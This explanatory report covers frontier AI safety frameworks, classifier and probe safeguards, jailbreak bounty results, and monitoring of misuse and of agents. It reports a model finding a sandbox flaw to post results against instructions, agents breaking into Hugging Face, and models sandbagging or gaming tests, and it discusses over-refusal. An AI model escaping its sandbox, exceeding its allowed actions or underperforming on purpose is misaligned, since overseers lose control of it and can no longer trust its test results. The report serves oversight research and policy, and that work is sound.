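Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Version 3.1 also added lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. One covers weapons attacks that would be significant but not severe. Another covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control.

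The company sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, staff investigate and plan a response, which usually includes new safeguards. If the model reaches a Critical level, they must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

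Google DeepMind applies its conditions at different times depending on the danger. Protections against misuse must be ready before external release, but not before staff use the model. Protections connected with AI research and misalignment must be ready before external release and before high-risk internal use. The company can continue developing a model without either kind of protection, but it requires adequate security for the weights during that work. It recommends a security level for each Critical threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The highest recommendation, level 4, applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

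| Developer | Thresholds | Safeguards required | When they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Generally, measures that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, plus security controls; only the latter for High self-improvement | High: mostly before release, with security during development and some cyber safeguards before large internal use. Critical: during development |
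| Anthropic | Known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive settings, automated research | Existing weapons protections or better; monitoring, alignment tests, security work and Risk Reports | Weapons protections continuously; no general rule that every safeguard must be ready before internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; two lower Tracked levels | Measures that make the remaining risk acceptable, plus security; a safety case at Critical levels | Misuse: before external release. AI research and misalignment: also before high-risk internal use. Security: during development |

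### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

Tests often don't show clearly which side of a threshold a model is on, because the inexpensive ones are much easier than the real task. A model that fails a quiz on laboratory problems probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but a model that passes might not be able to either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

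Once a model passes the easy tests, its developer can either wait for stronger evidence or assume the model is dangerous and apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to apply the safeguards without waiting.

A simple economic argument supports protecting a model even when the developer is unsure whether it is above the danger threshold. Let p be the chance that the model is above the threshold, H the expected harm from releasing such a model unprotected, r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Protection is worth having when p × r × H is greater than C. Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent 80% of an expected $20 billion of harm. They are worth having if p is above about 0.6%, so the developer doesn't need to think the model is probably dangerous. Nobody knows H well,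 and C should include the burden on legitimate biologists whose questions the safeguards block.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for its ASL-3 protections, but it could not clearly rule this out, so it released the model with those protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step. They included classifiers that checked requests and answers for dangerous weapons content, payments to outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and stronger defences against theft of the weights. Anthropic did rule out the need for the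 next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic said it could return to the weaker protections if further tests showed the model didn't need the stronger ones. But the stronger protections remain in place, and the company promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the product as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI had set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts.

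The rule was fairly easy to follow in both cases because the safeguards were ready when the tests became ambiguous. It is much harder to follow when the safeguards aren't ready. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had to pause the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

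None of the three companies' frameworks gives a numerical confidence level at which a danger counts as "ruled out". A developer that requires 99% confidence will apply safeguards much earlier than one that accepts 80%, even though both would be following the same rule.

### Vague thresholds

The definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to build working exploits for "many" well-protected systems, but it is unclear whether four out of ten would count. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", so its staff have to forecast what attackers will do as well as measure what the model can do.

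The developers mostly accept this. Google DeepMind writes that the science is still developing and its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It moved from fixed safety levels towards written arguments partly to stay flexible, and it acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. Anthropic says it also revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, only three months after the rewrite.

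Flexibility can be useful, because a company that fixed an exact test score in 2023 might now be using an obsolete test or training its models to do well on it. But the more discretion a company has, the more easily its release gate can become a formality. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new Tracked levels but criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on its own judgement with little external accountability. Outside review would help more than a more exact definition, because somebody will always have to interpret the results.

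### Tests that understate ability

A test shows what a model did with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. Other people may later get more out of the model with better supporting software or more time. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The company watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when necessary.

Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin. It can test more often or lower its alert thresholds if models improve faster than expected, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach its Critical levels. When judging how useful a model is for AI research, the company can also look at how much its own work has sped up, because an outsider is unlikely to try harder than Google to make a model useful for that purpose, though one might well try harder to turn it into a weapon.

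A margin helps less if the model performs badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and studies as a separate research problem. If OpenAI finds a model sandbagging, it plans either to use methods that overcome the behaviour or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests. The "cannot rule it out" rule does not solve this, because a model that deliberately fails an easy test appears to lack the capability the developer is trying to rule out.

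### Harms that fall under no threshold

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria suit a biological attack but not a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice or gradually reinforces a distressed person's delusions. Each of those cases harms one person or a few, and there may be no single moment when the harm happens.

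OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a lower threshold that includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Sixty deaths after sixty unrelated conversations apparently would not count.

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it agree enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. There were reports that this could be dangerous for people with mental illness, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Tests of dangerous ability were the wrong way to find this problem with the model's manner, because being more flattering doesn't make a model better at making weapons.

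OpenAI says it sets a high bar for what its Preparedness Framework covers so that the worst dangers get the most attention, and that it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. In 2025 it moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to usage rules, monitoring and investigations of abuse. That October it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Anthropic similarly points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google DeepMind points to Google's wider safety practices. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it calls this exploratory and limits it to large-scale harm.

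It makes sense to handle these harms separately, since testing for weapons knowledge has little in common with testing how a model treats a suicidal user, but the separate process can be weaker. OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model that crosses a High threshold until its safeguards are good enough. None of the three frameworks has an equivalent rule for a model that responds badly to a distressed teenager, so the company's ordinary launch process determines whether that result delays a launch.

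## Which safeguards stop harmful requests, and how well do they work?

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a program whose source code is public. Someone pastes the code into a chatbot and asks for a working attack. This person may be a criminal, or may work for the hospital and want to prove that a flaw is serious before paying to fix it.

A harmful request to a frontier model has to get past several layers of safeguards. The model may refuse because of its training. Separate classifiers check the request and the answer, and detectors monitor the model's internal activity. The company can also apply stricter rules to a suspicious account or send the request to a weaker model. Each company combines these layers differently.

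### What the model learns to refuse

Refusal training like GPT-4's teaches a model either to answer a request or to refuse it. But a flat refusal is a poor response to the hospital request, because much of what a defender wants is harmless. OpenAI therefore trains its models to give "safe completions", answers that help as far as the company's policies allow. Here the model might explain the flaw and how to repair it but leave out the attack. OpenAI also trains agents in simulated computer environments to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous text.

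OpenAI tested the models' resistance to cyber jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, and counted how often each model declined to give unsafe help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%), so chance does not explain the gap. The gap was wider in biology, where Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe requests and Sol refused 10.3%.

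These figures measure how well the main model alone resists a particular list of attacks. Sol's 41% is not an estimate of how often real criminals would succeed, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts and switched off the other safeguards. The comparison also favours Astra, because the attacking models were told to break earlier GPT models, and prompts chosen that way will make almost any newer model look better. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which is some evidence that Astra learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

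The remaining 8.5% is also not the chance that any one attempt will succeed, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can often reuse it until somebody blocks it. A fixed list also cannot adapt to the model's replies. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that change their approach over a conversation, and counted a model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra also beat the earlier models on this test.

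In OpenAI's tests, previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits when the other safeguards were on. Four outside firms found no new jailbreak that met the company's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

The refusal score also leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

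SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the models with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that on challenging requests in general, Astra is both safer and less prone to needless refusals, though some biologists may find that it refuses more of their harmless requests.

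### Stricter rules for risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary. At the normal setting, the model helps with many dual-use requests, those useful for both attack and defence. At the stricter setting, which OpenAI applies to accounts it judges to be higher risk, the model refuses most of them. An account that has spent a week probing other people's servers would get much less help with the hospital's program than an ordinary customer would.

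This works only if the company detected the earlier behaviour through its monitoring, and it does little to stop a criminal with a new account.

### Classifiers that read the request and the answer

An attacker who gets the main model to role-play still has to get the text past the classifiers, which don't take part in the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them.

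Anthropic's staff begin by writing a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects that allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of requests and answers on both kinds of subject. Anthropic has models translate and reword these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds ordinary harmless questions. It then trains two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of one) estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

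Anthropic tested two versions, the first of which was a prototype. Over two months, 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would get all ten questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which would have made it hard to sell.

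Anthropic then built a more practical version, this time for chemical weapons, and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The refusal rate on real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Human attackers had little success against the earlier version, but it was too strict to use, and the evidence for the practical version comes from automated tests.

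In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model protected by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

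Anthropic argued that its challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it would have fixed them. Both points are fair for chemical weapons, but the point about feedback is much weaker for the hospital request, because an attacker can run code and see within seconds whether it works.

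The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The prototype did have such gaps, as its most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their attempts combined.

Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a good argument about novices, but it is less reassuring about a trained chemist who is stuck on one step, and it hardly applies to an attack on a hospital, where one working answer may be enough.

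Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of each layer separately, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the request classifier cut the rate to 2%, and then adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because testers had often watered down their questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, for that generation of models, the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers.

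### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Further testing exposed a weakness in the original design. Each classifier checked only the request or only the answer, and an answer in coded language can look innocent without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and answer together. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

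To reduce the cost, the Anthropic researchers used work that the main model had already done. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very simple detector that turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe does little more than multiply and add, so it takes almost no computation compared with running a second language model. The researchers average its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

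In the finished system, the probe watches every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to an exchange classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then decides whether to block the answer. Anthropic ran the system silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with its three predecessors:

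| System | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving is real, at roughly fortyfold compared with the exchange classifier alone. The last improvement in robustness is less certain because it rests on testers finding only one vulnerability. If the new system had been as easy to break as the previous one, they would have found between one and two on average in the same number of attempts. Experts from outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the previous system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

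Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answer less accurate. Two jailbreaks that disguised both requests and answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

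OpenAI has used activation detectors for higher-risk uses since GPT-5.6 Sol. When a detector fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new detectors for each one. A developer using this safeguard therefore has to leave time for that work once the new model exists.

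### Why the checks form a cascade

Seriously harmful requests are rare, so a classifier has the same problem with false alarms as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector had. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 950 harmful requests a day and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

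If the service blocked everything the classifier flagged, it would block about a hundred harmless requests for each harmful one. Having people review the flags would be no better, because the company would need about 500 reviewers on duty every day if each can check 200 flags a day.

A slower, more careful check can then examine only the flagged requests. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones remain. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and ten reviewers could read them all. The slower check is practical because it reads about 101,000 requests instead of 100 million.

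The first check can be overly sensitive because requests it flags by mistake get a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second check, which would be 5.5 million requests a day in this example. OpenAI also uses two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to reason about safety identifies what kind of threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks dangerous answers.

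The single classifier missed 50 harmful requests a day, and the cascade misses about 100, because the second check wrongly clears some requests that the first one caught. The arithmetic assumes that the second check does well on requests that confused the first. If both make the same mistakes, the second adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well. To reduce shared mistakes, OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

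### Handing the request to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic said at launch that these switches affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

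Rerouting flagged requests to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms much less harmful. A hospital employee who trips the classifier still gets an answer from a good model, while a criminal gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, subject to that model's own safeguards. Anthropic could therefore flag many more requests than if every flag had meant a refusal.

The list of topics has since changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists offensive hacking, much dual-use biology, and some specialised work on building frontier language models. The system now sends biology and AI development requests to Opus 5 and hacking requests to Opus 4.8. If someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, the system blocks the request outright. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results,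 so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's question is harmless.

Users need to know when a safeguard has changed the answer. Otherwise, a researcher may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. Anthropic at first restricted Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling users, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and Anthropic made the restriction visible.

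Fable 5's safeguards did well in tests before launch. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This led to the directive that took the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration.

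The argument rests on what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one gets through only if it looks very innocent. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic was judging a failure of its own product without an agreed scale. It has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

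Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Over-refusal and the release date

Anthropic could nearly always catch more harmful requests by blocking more requests overall. Making the blocks narrow enough for customers to accept is the slow part, which is how over-refusal delays a release.

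A low overall refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for some users. Most people never ask about toxins, but some pharmacologists do so every day. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocked questions about isolating toxins would have blocked that research too.

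False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. Suppose an agent sends 200 requests while working on a large program, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Few customers would be happy with an agent that stopped that often.

When Fable 5 was nearly ready, its biology classifier could not reliably separate ordinary questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would delay general access by weeks or months. It launched instead with almost all biology requests going to the weaker model, and improved the classifier afterwards. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests.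 The August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but professional drug researchers still could not rely on Fable 5.

Anthropic could make that choice because most customers didn't need Fable 5's help with biology and had a decent substitute when they did. Doing the same for cybersecurity is harder, because programming is a large part of what people buy these models for, and looking for an ordinary bug can resemble looking for a way to break into a system.

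By September, Anthropic could loosen the cyber safeguards as well. *Made with Fable 5.1*, published by Anthropic, reports about 60% fewer interventions per session for people using the company's coding tool. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than better detection, because Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The hospital's security staff can now ask it to find the flaw in their records program. If they ask for a working attack to prove that the flaw matters, the request still goes to an Opus model, unless Anthropic has vetted them for wider access.

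## What monitoring must be running on the day of release?

The safeguards described so far mostly judge one request or one conversation. An attacker targeting a hospital's records program can spread the work over a month, asking for an explanation of the code one week and help with a script the next. The hospital's own staff might make either request. When OpenAI assessed the cyber risks of GPT-6 Astra, it considered whole campaigns because it assumed that users could combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

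To spot a campaign, a developer has to monitor how people use the model after launch. It also has to monitor what the model itself does, because an agent can cause harm that no user asked for. OpenAI counted both kinds of monitoring among the protections Astra needed before release.

### Why monitoring cannot wait until after launch

Some failures are too rare to show up in tests. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 58% chance of never appearing in 54,000 (0.99999⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.58). If the public gives the model ten million tasks a day, the same fault will occur about a hundred times a day.

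Tests miss other failures because they don't resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it from posting anything outside, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

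OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, built a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer also needs monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The episode supports this conclusion well, since OpenAI's existing tests had missed the behaviour and only its own staff were using the model. If the public had been the first users, OpenAI would have needed the monitor on the first day.

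Investigators also need records from before they knew what to look for, and a company that starts monitoring only after the first scandal won't have them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) reports that the company stopped a group from extracting its models' hidden reasoning and traced the earliest activity to the first week of July.

### From a flagged account to a ban

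Abuse monitoring starts with signals that the company can link to an account. One blocked request is weak evidence of abuse, because a badly worded question can trigger a classifier, but twenty on related subjects in a week are stronger evidence. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers its service for selling OpenAI models, describes looking for recurring content or behaviour of this kind.

A signal is harder to tie to a person when the account belongs to a business. A company that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's API may send requests from thousands of students through one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled version of the user's name or email address. OpenAI can then see that forty suspicious requests came from the same student without learning who that is, and can act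 against that student without cutting off the whole app.

When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reviews it too. Warning signs include repeated attempts to link several exploits into one cyberattack or to get actionable instructions in biology.

Human investigators then try to work out what the person is doing. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators start from their own detection tools, tips from intelligence partners, and public sources. Where the evidence allows, they identify who is behind the activity. They then ban the accounts.

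A ban is the most severe response. OpenAI can also watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. Users can appeal warnings and closures, which matters because investigators see only part of what a person is doing. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is coarse and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

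Developers also report some cases to the authorities. OpenAI (2024) described working with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, to detect images of child sexual abuse that people tried to upload to its image tools and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic shares intelligence on other kinds of abuse with authorities and industry partners where it considers this appropriate.

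Investigators' findings also improve the automated safeguards. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor partly on conversations that its investigators want it to catch in future. It also trains models to act safely in simulated environments, which it builds starting from real cyber-related traffic. Without monitoring, a developer would have to invent these examples.

### What investigators find

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles published under the experts' profiles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models had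 not generated the content on the institute's website, so a filter on ChatGPT's answers could not have exposed the copying, and someone had to read the site to find it.

A second Russian operation was even harder to recognise from its text. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who was employing them. Much of what the centre published was original research by these recruits. The Russian operators used ChatGPT for other parts of the campaign, such as faking leaked documents.

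Cyberattacks produce more cases. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared their methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but studied only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

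These reports are good evidence that monitoring finds serious abuse, but like OpenAI's 2022 review of GPT-3, they include only what the company caught. A company that bans more accounts may have better detection or more criminals among its users. The published cases are also a selection: according to an AP story carried by WDBO, Anthropic described those in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found, not as typical misuse.

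That report also doesn't show that the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that, apart from one case of distillation, none of the abuse involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June and was then offline for part of that month, so abusers had much more time with the older models.

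Each company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes ChatGPT users who were working on phishing and malware and wanted to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also linked an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. This was possible because Anthropic had published the details.

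### Monitoring the model's own actions

Misalignment monitoring looks for agents that exceed their instructions, regardless of who is using them. OpenAI first built it for internal use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version reviewed the company's coding agent sessions within 30 minutes after they ended and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers. Reviewing a session after it ends can reveal a bad pattern, but it is too late to interrupt the agent.

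On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published the outline of a broader system:

1. Cheap detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
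3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step is sensible because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Otherwise a team under pressure to finish a training run could keep investigating while the run continued. But the two time limits still allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and the long-running model took only an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. The monitor therefore cannot replace a secure sandbox or a model that stays within its restrictions.

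OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all internal use with tools. It estimates that monitoring needs additional compute equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models, not counting the compute used to update them.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a similar system to all tool-using public use of Astra. It reported a "significant compute cost" but gave no percentage, and the 20% figure applies only to its internal work. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the internal cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A developer has to reserve computing capacity for monitoring before launch, since serving the new model's users may otherwise take every chip it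 has. The compute overhead may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

A model may be a poor judge of models like itself. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a participant who described OpenAI's practice from the inside agreed that the company should watch for collusion, but still thought it made sense to use the most powerful models as the main monitors. The participant added that several monitors, including older models, check every session.

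The other worry is that monitors read the model's written reasoning, which research has shown is not always an accurate account of its motives, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than its predecessor's. This makes the record of the agent's actions more important.

### What happens when the monitor stops a task

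Suppose someone asks Astra to tidy a shared folder, and the agent starts deleting colleagues' files. In ChatGPT or Codex, a monitor may pause the conversation. The user can then open "Review findings", read an explanation, and compare the agent's recent actions with the original request. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises users to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. If they let it continue, the monitor stays on and can pause it again.

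Asking the user whether to continue is a reasonable way to handle false alarms, because the user often knows best what the agent was supposed to do. It offers less protection when the agent is harming somebody else, because a user in a hurry has good reason to click "continue" and the colleagues who are losing their files aren't asked.

The response also depends on how someone reaches the model. OpenAI offers software developers two main interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, and the monitor covers them differently:

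| Access to Astra | Monitored? | After a serious flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | The conversation pauses or ends; some users can review and resume it |
| Responses API, when OpenAI can link the requests in a conversation | Yes | The customer's software receives an error, and the conversation cannot resume |
| Responses API, when OpenAI cannot link them | Yes | The customer can receive an alert, but the system does not stop the work automatically |
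| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | No action from this monitor |

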